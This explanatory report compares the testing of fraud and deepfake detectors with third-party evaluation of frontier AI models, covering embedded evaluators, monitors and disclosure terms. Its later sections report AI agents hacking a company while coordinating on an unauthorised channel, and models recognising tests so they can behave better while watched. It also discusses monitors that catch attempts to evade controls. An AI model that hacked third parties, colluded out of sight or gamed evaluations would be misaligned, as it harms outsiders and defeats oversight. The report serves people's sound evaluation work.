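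A test organiser can make anonymous results more useful by publishing the list of entrants. Suppose four detectors miss 2%, 6%, 10% and 30% of attacks, and buyers know which vendors entered but not which result belongs to whom. The best vendor will identify itself. The other three miss about 15% on average, so the vendor at 6% looks better if it identifies itself too, and then so does the vendor at 10%. Buyers can work out the last one by elimination. If the list is secret, buyers can't infer anything from a vendor's silence, because it may not have entered.

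In practice many buyers won't follow these clues, so named results are better for products already on sale. Naming products does carry some risk of helping criminals, but it is limited because they can often find weak detectors by trying them. The organiser can reduce this risk by publishing the names only after vendors have had time to patch their products. For prototypes, anonymity may be justified if it gets companies to enter at all. The organiser should decide whether to name products before testing begins, when no vendor yet knows whether it would benefit from anonymity.

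## What should count as sufficient evidence that a product works?

How much evidence a vendor needs depends on what it claims. An outside laboratory's test on secret items is enough to support a claim that a detector recognises certain kinds of fake. A vendor should need a test in which people try to beat the detector before claiming that it stops attackers, and a controlled trial before claiming that it reduces a customer's losses. This proposed standard borrows from rules for medical tests, AI evaluation and advertising, but no regulator or laboratory has adopted it.

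### Start with the claim

A testable claim names the product's version and settings, the kind of attack, the people or items the detector screened, the threshold and the period. Medical researchers ask for similar details. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) explains that a medical test's detection rate and false alarm rate vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Similarly, a mail filter that runs behind another filter gets harder messages than one that works alone.

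Pindrop's *Video conferencing security when you need it most*, a product page from a company that sells voice fraud detection, reports a detection rate of 99% for known voice generators and over 90% for new ones, with a false alarm rate below 1%. These figures all come from the company's own collection of 20 million audio samples. The page is more specific than most advertising, and its separation of known generators from new ones is useful, but it does not give a version, date or threshold for the figures.

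Other tests of Pindrop's detector gave different results. In Podonos's audio benchmark, the detector caught 96.3% of the fakes and flagged 6.2% of the genuine clips as fake. Each false alarm rate may be right for the recordings used in that test, but a call centre can't tell which is closer to the rate it would get. The product page also cites a test by the broadcaster NPR in which the detector got 81 of 84 samples right. That result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 99%.

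The tester should write down the claim before testing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* offers guidance from government bodies to outside testers of AI models. It recommends defining precisely what a test will measure before running it, because the definition limits what anyone can later say about the result.

### Five levels of evidence

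| Level | Evidence | What the vendor may say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A figure with no published method | What the product is for, with no performance figure |
| 2 | The vendor's own test, with a published method | Both error rates "in our own test", with the conditions |
| 3 | A third-party test on a fixed, secret test set | Both error rates for the kinds of attack and user tested, with the date |
| 4 | A third-party test with an attack team on a stated budget | How often attackers succeeded at each spending limit |
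| 5 | A controlled trial in use, with repeated retesting | How much the product reduced one customer's losses, and at what cost to honest users |

The levels rate the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the product. A detector can do badly in a level 4 test, so a vendor that mentions its level should have to report the result with it. The levels also build on each other. An attack test still needs legitimate items, and a trial still needs an attack test, because criminals may not bother to adapt to a product that protects only some of a bank's customers for six months.

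A lot of advertising stays at level 1. Biometric Update's *How a global bank mitigates contact center deepfake threats*, a promotional page for a Reality Defender case study, says a bank detected deepfake threats with "99.99% accuracy". It doesn't give the number of calls or the false alarm rate, on which Reality Defender did badly in the Podonos benchmark.

Level 2 still depends on trust. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026) reports a test of an image detector made by the company Neural Defend. It attributes to the company the claims that the detector was frozen and had not been trained on the benchmarks, and says the test did not independently establish either one. Any results that vendors emailed to Podonos also belong at this level.

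At least one vendor must already meet roughly this standard under US law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, forbids claims about accuracy or about detecting spoofing without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. The company must also document the method, the number and source of the images, and anything that contradicts the results. The order doesn't require an outside tester. Breaking a final FTC order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's 2025 announcement of its settlement with Workado.

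The US identity rally is a good example of level 3. Virus Bulletin's spam test comes close, but it uses fresh mail instead of a fixed set. If the test set resembles real conditions, level 3 closes part of what Ho and colleagues call the "external-validity gap", the possibility that a benchmark score won't carry over to those conditions. Level 3 leaves out repeated attempts and actual losses, which levels 4 and 5 measure.

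### What every report should contain

Medicine has had a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. The current version, STARD 2015, has 30 items. An extension for AI appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). The checklist published with *AUDIT-AI*, a study that follows the extension, lists 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised. The plan for the extension, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic AI without such rules, so readers could hardly judge or compare the studies.

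Most of the items carry over to detectors. The table gives a minimum list, with the matching STARD 2015 items.

| The report must state | STARD items | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the intended use | 3, 4 | A vendor tests on people reading aloud, then recommends the product for phone calls |
| The version, settings and threshold, fixed beforehand | 10a, 12a | Someone picks the most flattering threshold after seeing the results |
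| Where and when the tester got the attacks and legitimate items | 6–9 | One vendor supplies attacks its product already recognises, or the legitimate items are too easy |
| Who decided the correct verdicts, and whether they knew the product's | 10b, 13b | A vendor's own filter determines which threats the vendor missed |
| What happened to items the product couldn't score | 15, 16 | A product gains by rejecting difficult items |
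| All four outcome counts, by type of attack and group of users | 17, 23 | A high average hides total failure on one generator |
| The number of independent campaigns, people or generators, and the margins of error | 18, 24 | Thousands of near-copies make a small test look precise |
| Any overlap with the product's training data | none | The product has already learned the answers |
| The attackers' goal, knowledge, tries and spending | none | One failed attempt passes for protection against persistent criminals |
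| A public registration and plan from before the test | 28, 29 | A vendor commissions five tests and publishes the one it passed |
| Who paid, and who could change or withhold the result | 30 | Buyers mistake a commissioned review for an open comparison |
| The date by which the product needs a new test | none | A vendor uses last year's score to sell this year's version |

STARD 2015 has no item for attackers because it covers medical tests, and a tumour doesn't change its appearance to get past a scanner. At levels 2 and 3, the report should state that nobody attacked the product during the evaluation.

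Items that a product refuses to score can change its results substantially. Corsound AI's voice detector scored 3,875 of the 4,524 clips in the Podonos benchmark because it doesn't accept short ones, and it missed 23.1% of the fakes it did score. If half of the rejected clips were fake and a bank let every rejected clip through, the bank would miss about 34% of all the fakes.

The four counts matter because a detector can have a good summary score and still miss most fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system whose AUC on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 is between 0.79 and 0.85, as good as any published result or slightly better. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, the system found only 24% of the fake videos, and it found 58% of the fake images.

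A reporting checklist alone changes little. Bossuyt and colleagues report that medical studies included an average of 1.4 more items from the STARD checklist after it appeared in 2003. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies in the journal European Radiology. Fewer than one in five gave the table of outcome counts, and only one gave a registration number.

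Making the list compulsory seems to work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 articles that the journal Radiology published in 2015, before it required the list, with 27 from 2019, after it did. The share that explained how the researchers had selected patients rose from 56% to 93%, and the share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. Other things may have changed in those four years. Many articles still left out a compulsory item, so someone has to reject incomplete reports. For detectors, that could be the body that keeps the register, or a large buyer that won't consider a product without a full report.

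### "99% accurate" in a call centre

Suppose a company advertises a voice deepfake detector for call centres as "99% accurate". The table below shows what the company could advertise at each level. The company, tests and results are invented.

| Level | What the claim becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Our detector checks calls for signs of a synthetic voice." |
| 2 | "In our own test in January, version 4.2 at its default threshold flagged 99% of 5,000 clips from ten voice generators and 1% of 5,000 clips of people reading aloud in English." |
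| 3 | "In a laboratory's test in March, version 4.2 at its default threshold flagged 91% of 2,000 fake phone calls from 20 generators (margin 87% to 95%) and 2.0% of 5,000 genuine calls (1.6% to 2.4%). It flagged 76% of the fakes from the five newest generators." |
| 4 | "In April, attackers with a trial account and three live calls per target got past version 4.2 for 22 of 100 targets when they could spend $50 on each, and for 40 when they could spend $500. At the same threshold it flagged 2.0% of genuine calls." |
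| 5 | "At one bank, from June to November, customers whose calls we screened suffered 20% fewer phone takeovers (5% to 32%) than other customers. We flagged 2.1% of genuine calls for an extra check." |

A claim that a product is 99% accurate doesn't show how many synthetic voices it catches. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) puts synthetic voices at 0.33% of calls to contact centres in late 2024, or 3,300 in a million. A product that flagged nothing would be 99.67% accurate on those million calls. A product that was 99% accurate would make 10,000 mistakes, and it could have caught all of the synthetic voices or none of them.

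The company's own test in January rules out the worst of these possibilities. At the error rates in that test, a bank that receives a million calls a month would catch 3,267 synthetic voices and wrongly flag 9,967 human callers, so about one flag in four would be correct.

The laboratory in March makes the task more realistic by sending every recording through a real phone call. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) recommends this for telephone banking, and its data include fakes fed directly into a call and fakes played through a loudspeaker. The laboratory also adds new generators and 5,000 different people speaking normally. Now only 13% of the detector's flags would be correct, although it would still be 98% accurate on the bank's calls.

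The margin of error around the 91% is wide because the 2,000 fakes come from only 20 generators. If results for fakes from the same generator have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 fakes give about as much precision as 180 independent ones.

The bank should also be cautious about the 0.33%, which comes from Pindrop's own detector. A detector with a 0.33% false alarm rate would flag that many calls even if every caller were human. If the true share were 0.05%, only about 2% of the flags would be right. A correct flag also doesn't always mean fraud, since Pindrop reports that virtual assistants already phone companies for real customers. The report has to specify whether it counts synthetic voices or attempted frauds.

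A call isn't trustworthy just because the detector let it through. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about pictures, since finding no sign of manipulation may only mean that the generator is unfamiliar. Call centre staff should therefore still check the caller's identity.

In April, the attackers do about as well at $50 per target as repetition alone would predict. Three independent calls, each with a 9% chance of success, would succeed for 25% of targets. The 40 successes at $500 show how much practice on a trial account adds. With 100 targets, the true success rate for that team and budget could be between about 30% and 50%.

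For the trial, the bank randomly divides two million customers into two equal groups. One group has only the old checks, and the other has the detector as well. Criminals take over 300 accounts by phone in the first group and 240 in the second. The reduction is only 20% because most of the criminals in this example speak in their own voices, which the detector correctly doesn't flag.

The detector also triggers about 63,000 extra checks on genuine calls, or 1,050 for each takeover prevented. If a check takes 90 seconds and staff cost $30 an hour, the bank spends about $790 on checks per prevented takeover, before the licence fee. That is worthwhile if a takeover usually costs the bank $5,000, but not if it costs $500.

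The level 5 claim would lapse unless the company kept retesting. If a retest in September found that the detector caught only 70% of fakes from a popular new generator, the company would have to print that figure beside the 20%.

### Objections

Small vendors can't afford all of this, and a standard that only large companies could meet would protect those companies from competition. Vendors can split the cost of building the secret test set. If the set costs $200,000 to build and each product costs $5,000 to test, 20 vendors would pay $15,000 each, while a vendor testing alone would pay $205,000. But an attack team has to start again on every product. In the example, its budget could reach $50,000, and repeating the test after a patch could double that. A bank that protects large transfers has good reason to pay for such a test, but a shop that mostly wants to stop crude fakes can rely on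 level 3.

Small vendors are less likely to get a clear result from a trial because successful frauds are rare. A bank with 100,000 customers and the same fraud rate would have 15 takeovers in one group and 12 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Several small banks could pool their results. A vendor whose client banks are too small even when pooled can't honestly claim to reduce losses by a particular amount, but it can still publish its results from the attack test, which doesn't depend on the size of the banks.

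Evaluators can address the worry that publishing test results helps criminals by giving different audiences different levels of detail. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on AI models from Canada's industry department, separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A regulator could see a description of the attack methods that is withheld from the public. A criminal who reads that attacks succeeded against 40% of targets at a cost of $500 learns that the detector can be beaten, but not how to beat it.

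Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test. ISED suggests that evaluators who can't release a dataset describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with synthetic examples. A second laboratory with access to the items could also repeat part of the test.

Products that change every week still need testing. Between full tests, the laboratory could send the live product 200 new fake calls a week, made with many different generators. A detector with a 91% detection rate would miss about 18. If the laboratory investigated whenever the detector missed 27 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the detection rate fell to 85%, it would investigate in about three weeks out of four, and at 80%, almost every week. These figures assume that the calls are independent. The laboratory should also test a sample of genuine calls each week, in case an update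 catches more fakes only by flagging more genuine callers too.

A test that counted only successful attacks would reward a detector for flagging everything, as one free detector in the Podonos benchmark did. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Corsound AI's detector flags only 1.0% of genuine speech but misses many fakes, while Reality Defender's has the opposite weakness. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a rival product, points out that in a contact centre Corsound AI's detector would let fraud through and Reality Defender's would block genuine customers.

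The tester can set a limit on false alarms before the test and measure the detection rate at that limit. *LAION-Mobile* (2026), which tests 12 image detectors on genuine smartphone photos, also reports how many fakes from other image collections each detector catches when false alarms are held to 1% and to 5%. By its standard, a detector is fit for use only if it beats guessing on recent AI images and wrongly flags no more than a low single-digit percentage of real photos.

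No single limit suits every buyer. Suppose the call centre lowers its threshold so that the detector catches 95% of synthetic voices, up from 91%, but flags 4% of genuine calls, up from 2%. In a million calls, it would catch another 132 synthetic voices and wrongly flag another 19,934 callers, or 151 for each extra synthetic voice caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the callers are asking for. A report should therefore give the detection rate at several false alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and repeat the attack test at the false alarm rate the buyer intends to use.

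## How does this compare with the testing of frontier AI models?

Outside evaluators also test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for signs that a model would deceive its developer. Since October 2026, some of them have worked inside AI companies, where they see material that vendors of fraud, phishing and deepfake detectors seldom show outsiders. But unlike many testers of detectors, they rarely publish error rates that readers can compare between companies.

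### From finished models to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. Some of the worst damage could happen earlier, while only the company's staff are using the model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

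In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. A contractor and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

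After the incident, interest grew in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had made a similar pledge and acted on it first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it can't publish all of its safety evidence because some would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

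*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic may be able to have findings removed from a report it can't block. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets.

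Evaluators can limit the damage by telling readers which conclusions rest on material they can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such material, though readers still can't check those conclusions themselves.

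### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the passages from OpenAI's post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
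| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks, no payment, one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find faults in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

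In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce details the terms of its access. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read each model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

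The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If the worst risks can arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, these may be the results the public most needs. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive them in the full report.

Apollo Research works under a different limit. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees say in discussions unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Refusing therefore has some public downside for a company, though readers still don't learn what the employee said.

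Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

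Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He also suspects that Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down.

Apollo Research has since complained about the scope of its pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can work against users. If so, a report that finds no subversion would provide little evidence about the parts of training that Apollo never saw.

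### What makes an evaluation credible?

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which would benefit from the conditions. The table compares the five conditions with the terms Transluce later accepted at OpenAI.

| Minimum condition | Transluce's pilot |
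|---|---|
| Evaluators keep editorial control. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, apart from the restrictions on publication |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, which can report disagreements | OpenAI chose four, each with its own subject |
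| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests, and only for a limited time | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information |
| Companies don't retaliate through lawsuits or loss of funding | The announcement mentions no specific protection |
| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Transluce sees selected models, tests and records |

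The pilot meets the second condition and much of the first. It clearly falls short of the fifth, and OpenAI's right to request redactions is broader than the third allows.

The forum has also written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. Disclosing terms against the same standard helps readers compare evaluations, even when none of them meets every condition.

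*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's own list of four areas and seven principles. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before evaluators publish. That period needs a fixed deadline, as it does for detectors.

Another proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this framework, which is by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors. The levels run from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. They put more weight on how deeply an auditor can look inside the company than do the five levels of evidence proposed earlier for detectors, which rise with how realistically a test treats attackers and losses.

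An evaluator with full access and complete independence could still run a test that doesn't answer the question, so neither the forum's five conditions nor the Assurance Levels replace a sound method. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers method.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside audits. Its governor has signed a law known as SB 315, according to MINT Research. Under the law's main provisions, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

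That is a stronger duty than any law places on vendors of detectors, but it only requires an audit of compliance. A company could follow every procedure in its framework and still have a dangerous model if the procedures are weak. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of what they find is published.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable new models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). A code of practice under the Act also covers evaluations by third parties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

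US federal testing relies on voluntary cooperation. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre that works on AI safety, have been answering informally to a White House office, raising concerns about their independence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. A government tester has no product to sell, but it may face political pressure, and outsiders can't judge its method if the documents stay secret.

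### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An evaluation can't reduce a risk unless someone acts on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that companies had done so. Its researchers identified 1,120 findings in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, and judged that 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

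The study counts a response only if the company publicly credits it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixes a fault counts as not having responded. The 86% figure reflects how seldom outsiders can confirm a fix, and the share of findings that companies actually ignored could be much lower. Governments did little about the findings. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

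Follow-up reviews would make it easier to tell whether a company has quietly fixed a fault or left it unfixed. After its first review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinions (METR, 2026). METR was tracking changes to a document, but evaluators could do the same for a model by repeating the original test after the company says it has fixed the fault.

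Access doesn't guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access to companies' operations produces useful results. Suppose evaluators spend six weeks reading a company's records and find no sign of subversion by its models. Readers can't tell whether the models behaved well or the evaluators searched badly unless they know how likely the search was to find subversion if there was any.

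Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. One claim in its pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evaluators could strengthen a test of that claim by having a colleague hide 50 staged attempts among the real records. The share they find is their detection rate, the measure used in earlier sections. Finding no real attempts would make the developer's claim more credible if they had found 45 of the staged ones, but would mean very little if they had found only five.

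### The two fields side by side

| | Detector testing | Frontier model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the product that customers get, with little view of its training data or blocked items | At some companies, unreleased models, training records and selected staff |
| Independence | AMTSO requires public tests to disclose conflicts, but laboratories may sell advice to vendors | The forum's conditions rule out other significant business, but companies may approve the evaluators' staff |
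| Secrecy of tests | The best tests use fresh mail or secret items, while others use public datasets | Some evaluators hide their prompts from the developer, but models may have learned published tests |
| Adaptive attack | Rare in public tests of commercial products | A normal part of the work, though few reports give a comparable cost |
| Numerical pass marks | Common | None shared by all companies |
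| Repetition | Quarterly for some email and website tests | Mostly single reviews and pilots, with annual audits required in Illinois |
| Publication | Many named scores, but private tests can stay hidden | Detailed reports with redactions, and sometimes nothing on internal models |
| Legal force | Advertising law, but no general duty to test | Duties in Illinois and the European Union |

Detector testing is ahead of frontier model testing on measurement. Detection rates and false alarm rates are defined the same way in every test, so readers can see when two laboratories disagree and ask why. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that scores on AI evaluations often lack such a clear meaning, and that it may be hard to say whether 90% is excellent or merely good. Virus Bulletin's email tests also use a constant supply of real attacks and repeat the same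 procedure every quarter. Frontier evaluators have little like this, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls for regular rounds across the industry.

Frontier companies could apply the methods of the detector tests directly to their own monitors, the software that watches for misbehaving models, because a monitor is a detector. METR has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, of which ten are attempts to get around its controls. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch nine of the ten but would also flag about 10,000 innocent actions. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. A report that gave only the detection rate would leave out how many flags staff would have to check.

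Evaluators of frontier models get more access than evaluators of defensive products, and fraud detection has the most to gain from adopting the same practice. An evaluator embedded at a payment company could find out which baseline the company used to claim that it detects "50% more fraud". They could also check whether the training data overlapped with the test data, and supervise the release of a random sample of blocked payments to measure false alarms. None of this would require the company to publish customers' records. The evaluator would still have to publish a report and be barred from selling services to the company, or the arrangement would become another private review.

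Detector laboratories could also adopt Transluce's practice of listing what access it requested and what the company refused. If a laboratory asked for a product's false alarm records and received none, it would say so, and buyers would know that the laboratory hadn't chosen to leave that gap in the results.

The financial terms also differ, since Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI while many detector laboratories depend on vendors' fees. But OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace for the pilot and decides who may enter. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who the evaluators are and what becomes public. A laboratory that buys a phishing filter as an ordinary customer has less access but doesn't need anyone's approval to test it.

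### Systems that recognise the test

Systems tuned to the test are a problem in both fields. Vendors can fit a voice detector to a benchmark's public recordings, and AI companies can train a model on published questions and answers. Manheim adds that developers often aim for better scores on known evaluations even when no answers have leaked. Keeping test items secret helps with both problems, but a company that runs its product on its own servers normally receives every item during the test. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. A similar arrangement would be valuable for testing deepfake detectors that run on vendors' servers.

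Unlike an ordinary detector, a frontier model may be able to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour, an ability Apollo Research (2026) describes as "evaluation awareness". To distort a detector's test results, someone at the vendor would have to recognise the tester's account and supply a better version. A laboratory can prevent that by buying the product anonymously. Anonymity is less effective with a frontier model, which may detect from the task itself that it is being tested.

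More tests of the same kind don't solve this. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, but recognises a share *a* of them and always behaves well in those. The earlier limit of about 3/*n* then becomes

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n\,(1-a)}$$

where *p* is how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. With 3,000 tests and no recognition, the upper limit is 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, only 300 are informative and the limit rises to 1%. The evaluator usually doesn't know *a*, so a spotless record may mean less than it seems to.

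Reading a model's chain of thought can help to estimate *a*, because a model sometimes mentions there that it may be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by studying records of real use, as Apollo Research plans to do with records of how OpenAI uses its own models internally. Using real mail in phishing tests has a similar advantage, because criminals didn't write their messages for a test.

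### What each field measures, and what a failure costs

A detector test measures how often a product makes each kind of error, whereas many frontier evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous at all. One success is enough to show that it can, but repeated failures may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right instructions or give the model the right tools. The same is true when an attack team tries to beat a detector, so the report has to state the team's budget.

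The harm an error does also determines how useful an average is. A shop's losses from missed frauds are usually small and recur often enough to measure, so the shop can weigh them against the cost of false alarms and replace the detector if the losses rise.

A serious failure of a frontier model could harm people who never bought or used it, as the attack on Hugging Face did on a small scale. Such failures may be too rare for testing to measure how often they happen. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes one less than once in a million tasks, an evaluator would need about 3 million independent and realistic tasks in which none occurred. Even that might not be reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic, because a company whose agents perform 10 million tasks a day could still have several a day. Evaluators therefore also have to judge whether the company would notice a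 dangerous action and stop it in time, which requires access to its monitoring systems, records and staff.
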